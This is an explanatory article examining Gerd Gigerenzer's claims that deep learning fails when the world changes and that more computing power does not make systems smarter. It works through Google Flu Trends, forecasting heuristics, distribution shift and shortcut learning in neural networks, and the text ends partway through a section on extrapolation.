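# Deep learning in unstable environments, and whether more computing power makes systems smarter

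## What is being claimed about deep learning, instability and computing power?

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called a neural network adjusts a very large number of internal values until its outputs match the answers in a set of examples. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots such as ChatGPT all use it. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, has spent his career studying how people decide when time and information are short. He doubts that deep learning is a general route to intelligence. In his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, and in related papers and interviews, he argues that complex algorithms do well when the future resembles the past and badly when it does not. He adds that more computing power makes algorithms faster but not smarter.

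### How a network learns, and where computing power goes

Gary Marcus describes how a neural network works in *Deep Learning* (2018). The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. The input units hold data such as the pixels of an image, the output units stand for the possible answers, and one or more hidden layers lie between them. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. These weights make up most of the network's parameters. During training, the network receives an input, such as a picture of a handwritten digit, and produces an answer, which the training program compares with the correct label. Back-propagation then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

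Let f(x; θ) be the network's answer to an input x when its weights are θ, and let L(θ) be the average error over the training examples. Each training step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the error rises most steeply and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Training produces a mapping from inputs to outputs. The network that set off the current wave of interest in 2012 had 60 million parameters and trained on roughly a million pictures in about a thousand categories. Gigerenzer told Behavioral Scientist, in *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, that a deep network is basically a sophisticated form of regression, the statistical technique of fitting a curve to data points.

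This process uses computing power, or compute, at two stages. Training compute is the calculation needed to find the weights. Inference compute is the calculation the finished system does each time it answers. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a nearly pure example of inference compute, although it was not a neural network. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) quotes one of its programmers, Joe Hoane, who said it played "through sheer speed of calculation", going through the possible lines of play and picking one.

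"Faster" can therefore mean several things. A faster chip running the same weights gives the same answer sooner. More training compute produces different weights, and so different answers. More inference compute can also let a system examine more alternatives before choosing one, which led to better moves in Deep Blue's case.

### The stable-world principle

*Psychological AI* restates a rule from the 2022 book that Gigerenzer calls the stable-world principle: "Complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations" for which large amounts of data exist. Human intelligence, he adds, evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. He told Behavioral Scientist that algorithms will be much better than people in games such as chess and Go and in routine industrial work. His examples of unstable situations include elections, financial crises, the spread of flu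 and whether a defendant will commit another crime. A German text by Convoco (2022), which is on the website of Gigerenzer's research centre in Potsdam, adds image recognition to the stable cases. This example is less obvious, because what counts as a cat doesn't change but cameras, lighting and backgrounds do.

The principle draws on an older distinction from decision theory. Gigerenzer reports that the economist Frank Knight (1921) first separated risk from uncertainty, and that the statistician Leonard Savage later described the same divide in terms of small and large worlds. In a small world, the decision-maker knows the full set S of future states and the full set C of their consequences. The situation is called risk if the probabilities are also known, as in a lottery, and ambiguity if they are not. Gigerenzer uses "uncertainty" for situations where nobody can list S and C completely,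 or where they change in unexpected ways. Probabilities must add up to 1 over all the outcomes, so they cannot be properly assigned without a complete list, and nobody can calculate the best course of action in advance. Gigerenzer (2024) notes in *The rationality wars* that Savage therefore confined his own theory, which weighs each consequence by its probability, to small worlds and dismissed its use as a universal norm for decisions.

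The two vocabularies do not match perfectly. Savage's examples of decisions beyond his theory were planning a picnic and playing chess, yet chess is Gigerenzer's standard example of a stable situation. Both descriptions are defensible, because the rules of chess never change but there are far too many possible games for anyone to work through. Planning a picnic is hard because something may happen that nobody thought of. More computing power directly helps with the number of possible games, as Deep Blue showed. It is much less clear whether it helps with unforeseen events, and a good part of the disagreement over Gigerenzer's argument is about that question.

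### The remark about computing power

In an undated interview about the book, Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, Gigerenzer argued that deep learning is not the route to true intelligence because "more computing power makes algorithms ...". By "smarter" he meant having intuition and common sense. A child who has seen one or a few American school buses can recognise all the others, whereas a deep network needs thousands of pictures and can still mistake a pattern of yellow stripes for a bus. He told Behavioral Scientist, by way of analogy, that a car with millions of horsepower is faster but is still a car.

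In the interview, Gigerenzer was answering a view he considers widespread, that people need only wait for AI to improve. In the book excerpt *From the Page* (2025), he cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who saw no reason "to set limits on what AI can do". *Psychological AI* answers the same view more mildly, saying that "computing power is sufficient for only specific kinds of problems". This allows that power may be all that some problems require, whereas in the interview Gigerenzer said that more power adds nothing except speed.

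There is a similar gap between two of Gigerenzer's statements on uncertainty. In the Fractal interview he maintained that there is "no evidence" that deep learning does better under uncertainty than heuristics, simple rules that deliberately ignore part of the available information. Yet he also describes a comparison of flu forecasts in which a neural network predicted best three to four weeks ahead. One to two weeks ahead, no model beat the simplest rule, which was to repeat the latest figure.

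His position has changed little since the arrival of modern chatbots. In August 2025 he called ChatGPT "a statistical machine" in *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors*, an interview with his old university, LMU, and advised readers not to get worked up about stories of an all-powerful superintelligence. The notes to the El Podcast episode *Why AI Still Loses to Humans* quote him as saying, "AI works well where tomorrow is like yesterday; under uncertainty, it falters." He also told the Swiss trade outlet persoenlich.com, in *Risikokompetenz* (2026), that logic and statistics help with calculable risks, while uncertainty also calls for intuition and heuristics.

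He criticizes one family of methods and the belief that more computing power will make it work everywhere. He does not claim that machines inherently fail under uncertainty. Since September 2025 he has belonged to a research group in Bielefeld that, according to InterSpaces' *Robust Decision Heuristics for Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), looks for robust AI algorithms in how people and insects make decisions.

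### Two ways for new cases to differ from old ones

Machine-learning researchers use more exact terms for the idea that "the future resembles the past". The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training examples come and how often each kind occurs. A new case is in-distribution if it is typical of the training distribution, and out-of-distribution if it is rare or absent there. Distribution shift means that the cases in use differ as a group from those in training.

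If x is the input and y is the correct answer, their joint distribution is P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x). P(x) describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) describes how likely each answer is for a given input. There are two kinds of shift because either factor can change while the other stays the same.

P(x) can change when a medical model is used on a different group of patients. For example, one hospital develops a model that predicts the survival of cancer patients, and a second hospital, whose patients are older, adopts it. If the same test results carry the same prognosis in both hospitals, only the mix of inputs has changed. The model may still predict poorly, because few of its training examples resembled the new patients. The second hospital may also treat its patients differently, in which case P(y|x) changes as well.

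A thought experiment in *Psychological AI* illustrates a change in P(y|x) alone. A parent must choose between letting a child swim in a river and letting it climb trees. Among many hundreds of children, there has been one accident in the river and a dozen falls from trees, so the river has the better safety record. But yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child there. The input is still a child swimming in that river, but the probability of harm is now higher.

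The two kinds of shift call for different remedies. Examples from more hospitals would help with the first, but in the crocodile example, which illustrates the second, a longer record of safe swimming only strengthens the wrong answer. Gigerenzer's best-known case is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from internet searches. It underestimated flu activity for months after the swine flu arrived in 2009, and this failure was at least partly due to the second kind of shift.

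### Unfamiliar cases in an unchanging world

Out-of-distribution cases can arise even in a stable world. The computer game Tetris has fixed rules and, by a figure that Gigerenzer cites, about 1.6 × 10^60 possible states. A machine that had visited a billion states every second since the beginning of the universe would have seen fewer than 10^27 of them. Almost every position is therefore new to any player. Many of these positions resemble earlier ones closely enough to cause no trouble, but others may differ enough to make a network fail.

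Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, had shown such a failure in a small experiment in 1997. He trained networks to return whatever number they received, so that 12 gave 12. The numbers were in binary, with one unit for each digit, and the training set contained only even numbers. The networks handled the even numbers they had seen and some they had not, but failed on all odd numbers. Given 15, for instance, a network returned 14. This happened because every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the unit for the last digit had never had to switch on. Adding hidden units or layers did not help. The networks were tiny by today's standards, and the result establishes nothing about current systems, but Marcus's networks failed even though the rule they had to learn never changed.

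Marcus concluded from this that networks in general interpolate, filling in answers between known examples, but could not extrapolate beyond the space those examples covered. One of the ten concerns about deep learning in his 2018 paper is that the technique presumes a largely stable world and should work better for Go than for politics or economics. Gigerenzer's book made a similar argument four years later. Marcus also observed that "all statistical techniques suffer from deviation from their assumptions", which suggests that some of the problem is not specific to deep learning.

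François Chollet, who created the widely used deep-learning library Keras, argued in *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras blog, 2017) that the limits lie in the networks themselves. He described a network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations, like the movements of a hand uncrumpling a ball of paper. The transformations must be smooth because gradient descent, the training method, needs an error that varies gradually with the weights. Chollet argued that most computer programs either cannot be expressed as such a transformation of practical size or cannot be learned this way from any amount of available data. He considered even a sorting procedure tremendously difficult for a network to learn, and wrote that more layers and more data could "only superficially palliate" the problem. In his terms, networks achieved local generalisation, to cases very close to their training data,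 while people were capable of extreme generalisation, to situations they had never met.

Chollet's main example no longer holds. He wrote that nobody could train a deep network to turn a product description into working code, even with millions of examples, and language models now do this routinely. However, they write a program piece by piece and can run and correct it, while he had in mind a single mapping from description to code. Their success therefore does not settle what one pass through a network can represent, but it does show that it was risky in 2017 to use such an argument to predict which tasks would stay out of reach.

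### Weak and strong readings

Gigerenzer makes an instability claim, that deep learning fails in situations that change unexpectedly, and a compute claim, that more computing power makes machines faster but not smarter. Each claim has a weak and a strong reading, and different evidence would count against each reading.

| Reading | Meaning | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Instability claim, weak | Deep learning tends to fail in situations that change unexpectedly. | Over many such situations, networks keep most of their accuracy, or regularly predict better than people and simple rules. |
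| Instability claim, strong | No amount of scale or refinement can fix this. | Larger or better-trained networks lose less and less accuracy under changes that their makers did not foresee. |
| Compute claim, weak | Computing power alone is enough for only some kinds of problem. | Computing power alone, without new data or methods, brings success on every kind of problem, including forecasts of human behaviour. |
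| Compute claim, strong | More computing power adds speed and no new ability. | With more computing power, a system of the same design solves problems that its smaller version fails at however long it runs. |

Gigerenzer's wording moves between these readings. On slides for a 2021 talk, he wrote only that complex models "likely" predict well in stable situations and simple ones in uncertain situations, which is the weak instability claim. He comes much closer to the strong claim when he predicts that fully self-driving cars, able to cope with all conditions without human backup, will never arrive. The weak claim describes a tendency, so a few exceptions, such as the neural network that won at three to four weeks, do little to undermine it. But a single well-documented exception casts serious doubt on a claim that something can never happen.

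The instability claim also needs a standard of comparison. Some events are impossible for any forecaster to predict, so a network's failure to predict them isn't evidence of a weakness particular to deep learning. The claim is meaningful only if people or simple rules would have done better with the same information and the same warning. In the river example, the parent does well only because the neighbour has already brought the news, and every method would have let the child swim the day before.

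"Smarter" is harder to define. If it requires human understanding, no test result could count against the compute claim, which would no longer be a prediction about what machines can do. The school-bus example suggests a measurable definition, based on how many examples a system needs and how well it handles cases unlike them. Under that definition, the strong reading conflicts with a well-known position in AI research. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken those built on human insight.

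## What does the Google Flu Trends case show?

Sutton's position implies that a method with more data and computing power should eventually beat one built on human insight. Gigerenzer's most detailed counterexample is Google Flu Trends, which Google developed in 2008 and closed in 2015. Over the eight years its estimates cover, a rule that repeated the latest official flu figure would have had about half the error of Google Flu Trends.

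### How Google built the model

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are flu-related, but each week's figure appears only on the Friday of the following week. Google's engineers wanted an estimate without this delay. They compared the CDC's past figures with how often people had searched for each of 50 million terms. According to Gigerenzer, they tested 450 million candidate models. The model they chose used 45 terms.

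The finished formula was small. Wilson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Social media*, describe a linear model that links the log odds of a flu-related visit to the log odds of a flu-related search. If V is the share of visits and S is the share of searches that use the chosen terms, such a model has the form

log(V / (1 − V)) = β₀ + β₁ · log(S / (1 − S)),

where β₀ and β₁ are numbers fitted to past data. Most of the calculation went into choosing the terms, and this was also the risky step. The training data ran from 2003 to 2007, which is at most 260 weeks. Among 50 million terms, some will match so short a record by accident. Others will match because people search for them in winter, whether or not there is flu.

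On data from 2007 to 2008, Google Flu Trends' estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Wilson and colleagues cite this as 97% accuracy, but correlation only measures whether two series rise and fall together. Estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15, even though each is 10 too low. The example is from *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), in which Gigerenzer and three co-authors tested the service.

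Swine flu broke out in the spring of 2009 and spread through the summer. Flu Trends missed it because it had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter. Google responded by enlarging the model to about 160 terms. From August 2011 to September 2013, the enlarged model overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than 50%. The engineers asked whether the model was still too simple. They updated it again in 2013 and 2014, and Google shut it down in 2015.

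The two failures probably had different causes. In 2009, flu spread outside its usual season. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the later overestimates came from news coverage, which prompted people to search for flu, and from other illnesses with similar symptoms. The same volume of searches then corresponded to fewer flu patients, so P(y|x) had changed. Adding more search terms was a poor remedy because news coverage could also increase searches for the new terms.

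### The test against last week's figure

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Flu Trends with the recency heuristic, which predicts that the share of visits that are flu-related this week will equal the most recent share the CDC has published. If o_t is the CDC's figure for week t and p_t is the prediction for that week, the rule is p_t = o_{t−1}, which has no parameters to fit. The comparison covered every week with a Flu Trends estimate, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015.

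The heuristic's mean error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Flu Trends. Gigerenzer reports the same test as 9% against 20%. The first pair of figures averages the absolute errors |p_t − o_t|, so the winter weeks with many flu patients count most. The second pair divides each week's error by that week's true figure before averaging, so an error of half a percentage point counts as 10% when 5% of visits are for flu and as 50% when 1% are. Flu Trends had 1.9 times the heuristic's error on the first measure and 2.2 times on the second, which suggests that its disadvantage was greatest in weeks with few flu patients.

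This test somewhat favored the heuristic because the researchers used the CDC's final, revised figures, which nobody had on the Friday in question. When they reran it with first-release figures for the weeks where these exist, the heuristic's error was 0.27 points against 0.42 for Flu Trends, or 13% against 20%. A linear regression on the same single figure, with two parameters re-estimated every week, had a slightly lower mean error than the heuristic, at 0.24 points, but the heuristic was closer in at least half of the weeks.

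The researchers also tried using the figure from a year earlier as the prediction. This rule missed the swine flu, and its error was 0.73 points, nearly twice that of Flu Trends. It is as simple as the recency heuristic, since both use one past figure and no parameters, but its figure is much older.

The comparison was also uneven because the two methods had different information. The heuristic started from a count of doctor visits, while Flu Trends, at least in its original form, worked from searches. The result shows that last week's count was a better predictor than 45 or even 160 search terms, but not that searches add nothing to the count. *Combining Search, Social Media, and Traditional Data Sources to Improve Influenza Surveillance* (2015) describes a model that combined Google searches with Twitter posts, hospital records and reports from volunteers. The combined model predicted better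 than any of its sources alone, and it made its predictions a week earlier than Flu Trends with about the same accuracy.

### A sudden jump in level

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published four commentaries on the test. In one, *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the Oxford econometrician Castle (2021) pointed out that the recency heuristic is what statisticians call the random-walk forecast, and explained why it copes well with sudden change.

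Suppose the flu level varies around a constant mean μ, which then shifts without warning to μ*. A forecaster who estimated μ correctly but does not notice the shift will be wrong by about μ* − μ every week from then on. The random-walk forecast makes this error only once, because its next prediction starts from a figure that already includes the shift, whatever the cause. The table shows a jump from 2% to 5%, leaving out all other variation.

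| Week | Actual level | Forecast from old mean | Error (points) | Recency forecast | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 (jump) | 5% | 2% | 3 | 2% | 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 5% | 0 |
| 4 | 5% | 2% | 3 | 5% | 0 |

After ten weeks at the new level, the errors add up to 30 points for the old mean and 3 for the heuristic.

Relying on last week's figure makes the heuristic less accurate in calm periods. Let each week's figure be μ + ε_t, where ε_t is random noise with variance σ². A forecast of μ has the error ε_t, with variance σ². The heuristic's forecast also includes last week's noise, so its error is ε_t − ε_{t−1}, with variance 2σ².

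These two results determine how often jumps must happen for the heuristic to be the better choice. Suppose the other forecaster takes k weeks to notice a jump of size d and correct the mean. Over N weeks with one jump, the expected sum of squared errors is Nσ² + kd² for the forecaster and 2Nσ² + d² for the heuristic. The heuristic does better if N is less than (k − 1)d²/σ². This threshold is 144 weeks, or a little under three years, for a jump of 3 points, noise with a standard deviation of half a point and a delay of five weeks. If the forecaster fully corrects the mean after a single bad week, k = 1 and the heuristic never does better.

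The variance doubles only if the noise in one week is unrelated to the noise in the next. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the heuristic's error is 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is below σ² whenever ρ is greater than one half. Flu rises and falls over many weeks, so ρ is high and the heuristic does well even without jumps. When ρ is close to 1, the best regression on last week's figure predicts nearly that same figure, which is probably why the two-parameter regression gave almost the same forecasts as the heuristic in the main test.

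The heuristic does badly during exponential growth. If the level doubles every week, from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%, the heuristic always predicts half the true figure, and the gap in percentage points keeps growing. Castle wrote that the rule "cannot hope to forecast" in this phase of an epidemic, and that simple heuristics are no use for assessing the effects of policies such as lockdowns.

Castle concluded that Katsikopoulos and colleagues had confused simplicity with adaptability. A model that always predicts the same mean is about as simple as a model can be, but it fails after the level of the data shifts suddenly. A large model can do well if it can correct for such shifts. Her example is the winner of the M4 forecasting competition, which combined a recurrent neural network with a classical smoothing method. She also thought search data had some value. Her co-author Jurgen Doornik had found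 that searches for "cough" and "high fever" were associated with more flu visits, and searches for "school holidays" with fewer.

### The argument over simplicity

Katsikopoulos and colleagues had also offered a statistical explanation. A model's expected error includes bias, the distance between its average prediction and the truth, and variance, the amount its predictions would change if it were trained on a different sample. More parameters usually reduce bias and increase variance, and a model with high variance tends to overfit, or fit chance patterns in its training data. A rule without parameters has no variance in this sense, so it can predict more accurately even if its bias is larger.

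Castle replied that careful selection can control overfitting. With 10,000 irrelevant variables and a significance threshold of 0.0001, only one gets into the model on average. The same threshold would let in 5,000 out of 50 million irrelevant search terms, so Google would have needed a far stricter one. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) objected in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* that cutting 50 million terms to 45 had not saved Flu Trends. They argued that no threshold can deal with an unexpected later shock. They are right, but such shocks are a separate problem from overfitting. A search term can track flu well for years and stop doing so when the news changes who searches for it. Castle made the same distinction when she wrote that good models sometimes forecast badly because of events nobody anticipated.

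In another commentary, *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor questioned whether the trade-off between bias and variance applies to modern networks. They noted that a neural network with enough parameters to fit its training data exactly can still predict new data well, sometimes better than a smaller network. They knew of no study of this effect in forecasting, so the effect removes one argument for simple rules but doesn't show that large networks forecast well.

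They also objected that the test used a single time series and gave only point forecasts, without the range of likely values that hospitals need for planning. The first objection is only partly fair. The heuristic beat Flu Trends in most weeks in all ten US surveillance regions, although these regions share the same epidemics and so are not independent tests. Ben Taieb and Taylor proposed training one "global" model on many regions at once. Because a disease reaches some places earlier than others, such a model could learn how an outbreak usually develops and apply this where one is just beginning. The recency heuristic lacks this information during rapid growth.

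The authors of the test had their own remedy for growth, the trend-recency heuristic, which predicts that the latest change will repeat itself:

p_t = o_{t−1} + (o_{t−1} − o_{t−2}).

When the level doubles every week, this rule predicts 3% instead of 4%, then 6% instead of 8%. Its predictions are too low by a quarter, compared with half for the original rule. After the jump from 2% to 5%, however, it predicts 8% for the following week, a second error of 3 points. With independent noise, its error variance in calm periods is 6σ², three times that of the original rule.

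These differences hardly affected accuracy on the flu data. The researchers multiplied the latest change by a factor a, where a = 0 gives the recency heuristic and a = 1 the trend-recency heuristic, and tested values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The mean error stayed between 0.172 and 0.198 points, about half that of Flu Trends. The paper also cites an Austrian magazine report that a simple trend rule had forecast COVID-19 cases better than the government's expert team, but a single magazine report is weak evidence.

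The two sides were fairly close by the end of the exchange. Katsikopoulos and colleagues replied that the question is which kind of model, simple or complex, suits which situation, rather than which is more accurate. They called comparisons between global models and simple heuristics in unstable environments an excellent direction for research. This position is more modest than Gigerenzer's remark that there is "no evidence" for deep learning under uncertainty.

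### Neural networks on the same problem

Flu Trends was a linear model, so its failure is not direct evidence about deep learning. It is more relevant to the claim that more computing power makes systems smarter. Google more than tripled the number of search terms after the swine flu, but the mean error from then on was 0.38 points, the same as for the whole period. More calculation on the same kind of data did not help, which supports the weak reading, that computing power alone is enough for only some kinds of problem.

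For neural networks the evidence comes from later studies. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a network for data that arrive in sequence. It keeps a memory h and updates it at each step by the formula

h_t = (1 − z_t)h_{t−1} + z_t h̃_t,

where h̃_t is a candidate for the new memory, based on the latest data, and z_t is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates every time. If z_t is close to 1, the network drops most of its old memory. A GRU can therefore adapt quickly to a change, provided that its training has included changes from which it could learn to do so.

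Aiken, Nguyen and Santillana (2019), in *Towards the Use of Neural Networks for Influenza Prediction*, tested a GRU on US states and cities. It had lower errors than the leading data-driven methods in forecasts more than two weeks ahead. Gigerenzer cites a comparison from their longer 2021 paper, in which no method beat recency at one to two weeks and the network was best at three to four. Castle's analysis helps explain this pattern. The flu level has little time to change in one week, so the latest figure is hard to improve on. Over a month, the usual rise and fall of a flu season matters more, and a network can learn its shape from earlier years.

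The COVID-19 pandemic then disrupted that shape. Turner, Hulme-Lowe and Nagraj (2022), in *Forecasting Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared a neural network with several statistical models on weekly forecasts from February 2021 to May 2022. In Gigerenzer's summary, the simplest of the six models predicted best and none of the others consistently beat the recency heuristic. Turner and colleagues more cautiously reported that the network, which had forecast well before the pandemic, still forecast well for some places and horizons but poorly for many others. The simplest model, exponential smoothing, ranked in the top half nearly 75% of the time.

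Exponential smoothing estimates the current level as ℓ_t = αy_t + (1 − α)ℓ_{t−1}, where y_t is the latest figure and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1 it is the recency heuristic, and with α near 0 it behaves almost like a fixed mean. The most dependable model in the test thus used older data, with α controlling how quickly it discounted them.

### Flu and COVID-19 forecasts since then

A test published in August 2026 gave clearer evidence against the networks. In *Predicting influenza in the post-COVID era*, Din, Woldegerima and Wu (2026) trained three kinds of network on monthly flu cases and temperatures in Ontario from January 2014 to July 2017. They then had the networks forecast one month ahead from August 2022 to November 2025, after two years with almost no flu. The recency heuristic, also called persistence, had a root mean squared error (a measure that penalises large misses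 heavily) of 2,359 cases. The error was 2,822 for the GRU, 2,941 for a transformer (the type of network behind today's chatbots) and 2,974 for an LSTM (an older relative of the GRU). The networks got the timing of the flu seasons roughly right but greatly underestimated the new peaks.

In the earlier comparison, the GRU had done better at a horizon of about a month, so the change in conditions seems to have reversed the order. But this was a very hard test for any network. There were only 31 training examples, and they ended five years before the test began. Each network received the latest month as an input, but its weights had been trained on the smaller epidemics of earlier years. Din and colleagues wrote that the results do not indicate a failure of deep learning, and they recommended models that keep learning as new data arrive.

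Other networks have done well with search data, the source of Flu Trends' errors. *Neural network models for influenza forecasting with associated uncertainty* (Morris, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained on searches and past flu rates forecast flu in the United States better than the best earlier methods. *A Deep Learning Framework for Using Search Engine Data* (2025) reports an R² above 0.82 for forecasts one to two weeks ahead, using searches on the Chinese engine Baidu. R² measures how much better a forecast is than always predicting the average, which is easy to beat for flu. On the assumptions used above, the recency heuristic has an R² of about 2ρ − 1, so it would reach 0.82 if the correlation between neighbouring weeks were 0.91.

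The CDC routinely makes the harder comparison in its forecasting contest, FluSight. Outside teams submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, and the official baseline is a form of persistence with a range around the latest figure. Mathis and colleagues (2024) evaluated forecasts of flu hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead. Only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the 2021–22 season, when flu was still irregular, but 12 of 18 beat it the following season. The entries included many kinds of model, so these figures show how hard persistence is to beat in general, not just for neural networks.

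Google has since returned to epidemic forecasting with a very different system. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes a language model that writes and rewrites forecasting programs while a search procedure keeps the versions that score best. Fourteen of these programs predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the CDC's ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many teams and is usually harder to beat than persistence. This is a notable success for a method that depends on large amounts of computing power. However, the comparison was retrospective, and Flu Trends had also matched past data very well before the swine flu arrived.

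## Why do trained networks fail on cases unlike their training data?

Google Flu Trends failed even though it had closely matched past data, because testing a model on past data only measures how well it does on similar cases. Neural networks can also do well on familiar cases and fail on different ones, partly because of how they learn and partly for reasons that would affect any method, including human judgement.

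### What a good test result guarantees

Suppose a network labels 5% of 10,000 test pictures wrongly. If the pictures are a random sample of those it will process in use, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this measured error is far from the true error. With m pictures, the probability that the two differ by more than t is at most 2exp(−2mt²). Here, the probability that they differ by more than two percentage points is less than 1 in 1,000. The error on the training pictures comes with a weaker guarantee, because the network's weights have been adjusted to fit those pictures.

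The guarantee holds only if the sample is random. A sample of daytime pictures, however large, sets no limit on the error at night. The guarantee also covers only the average error, so a network can fail on every case in a group that makes up 0.5% of the total and still be right 99.5% of the time.

### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what one can still guarantee when the setting changes. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then goes to a new user. Let S be the old setting (the source), T the new one (the target), and h a model from some class H of possible models. Leaving out a correction for limited samples, the bound is

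ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ,

where ε_T(h) is the model's error rate in the new setting.

The source error ε_S(h) is how often the filter misjudges the old users' mail. Ordinary training reduces only this term.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how far the two collections of mail differ in ways that matter to models in H. Any two of these models disagree on some fraction of the old mail and some fraction of the new. The largest gap between these two fractions, over all pairs of models, is ½ d(S, T). Calculating it doesn't require knowing which messages are spam. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related quantity by training a classifier to tell old mail from new. If the two are easy to tell apart, the divergence is large.

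The joint error λ is a model's error on the old mail plus its error on the new mail, for the single model that makes this sum smallest. It is large when users disagree about what counts as spam, because no single filter can then satisfy them all.

The proof compares h with h*, the best model for both settings. On the new mail, h can only be wrong where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the new mail at most ½ d(S, T) more often than on the old mail, where they can only disagree if at least one of them is wrong. So the error of h on the new mail is at most its error on the old mail, plus ½ d(S, T), plus the errors of h* on the old and new mail.

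The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so a model may still do very well in a setting that differs greatly from the old one. Low source error and low divergence don't guarantee success either, because λ may be large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually takes at least some labelled cases from the new setting. In Gigerenzer's river example, the input is the same before and after the crocodile arrives, so the divergence is zero, and a model with a long record of safe swimming has a source error close to zero. Only λ reflects the danger, and the parent can't know λ until the neighbour brings the news.

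The correction for limited samples makes the full bound too large to be a useful limit on the error of large networks. The correction grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of cases that models in H can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled cases from each setting, the correction alone is more than 20, while an error rate can't exceed 1.

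### How a network comes to rely on a shortcut

A network can do well in training by using a cue that only happens to go with the right answer. Suppose it must tell cows from camels, and the background matches the animal in 95% of the training pictures, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal's shape, as far as the network can make it out, gives the right answer in 90%. Training favours the background because using it gives an error of 5% rather than 10%. In a new collection where the background matches only 20% of the time, a classifier that uses the background has an accuracy of 20%, while one that uses shape would still have an accuracy of 90%.

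A network that used both cues would still have this problem. If the two cues go wrong independently, the background is right and the shape wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of training pictures, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The background is therefore right in about 68% of disagreements, so the most accurate policy in training is to follow it whenever the cues disagree. In the new collection, however, the shape is right in 97% of disagreements.

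If H contains only these two classifiers, half the divergence is 60 points, because they disagree on 14% of the training pictures and 74% of the new ones. The shape classifier has the lower total error across the two settings, so λ is 10 + 10 = 20 points.

| Classifier | Training error | Upper limit for new error | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 5% | 5 + 60 + 20 = 85% | 80% |
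| Shape | 10% | 10 + 60 + 20 = 90% | 10% |

The bound holds in both cases, but it sets a lower limit for the classifier that fails, and we can't tell from it which cue will keep working.

Which of the two kinds of shift this example shows depends on what counts as the input. A camel on grass is still a camel, so if the input is the whole picture, P(y|x) has stayed the same and only the mix of pictures has changed. But for a learner that receives only the two cues, the right answer to the same input has changed.

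Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, describe how this happens during training. Early on, the network learns to use an easy cue that labels most examples correctly and confidently. These examples then contribute almost no error, and so almost no gradient to push the weights towards other features. The remaining error comes mostly from the minority of examples where the cue is wrong, and the network tends to memorise these one by one.

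Researchers measured the effect on Waterbirds, a standard test in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. An ordinary classifier was right on 88.8% of pictures from the training distribution, but on only 32.2% of the group it handled worst. On tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 78.3%.

Li and colleagues then changed what the network learns. An ordinary classifier estimates P(y|x), the probability of each label given the picture, so it can rely on any cue that predicts the label. A generative classifier learns P(x|y), how likely a picture is given its label, so it has to model the bird as well as the background. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer the label. Its accuracy was 79.4% on the worst Waterbirds group and 90.8% on the new hospital, without any information about which cue was misleading.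 Under the same condition, three methods designed to counter shortcuts reached at most 32.9% on Waterbirds.

A refinement of the method removed much of the failure without any new data, which counts against the strong instability claim. Some of the failure remained, and on a test with online comments the generative classifier lost about 11 points of accuracy on ordinary cases. The refinement could help on Waterbirds only because the bird's species determines the label, which makes the bird a better cue than the background. In the example with cows and camels, the background is the better cue in the training pictures, and a generative classifier given the same two cues would rely on it too.

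### Straight lines outside the training range

Shortcuts fail on new combinations of familiar features, but networks also fail when a quantity lies outside the range they saw in training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which are among the most common. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. As a value fed to the network keeps growing in one direction, each unit's output eventually either stays at zero or rises at a constant rate. The network's output is then a sum of straight lines, which is itself a straight line.

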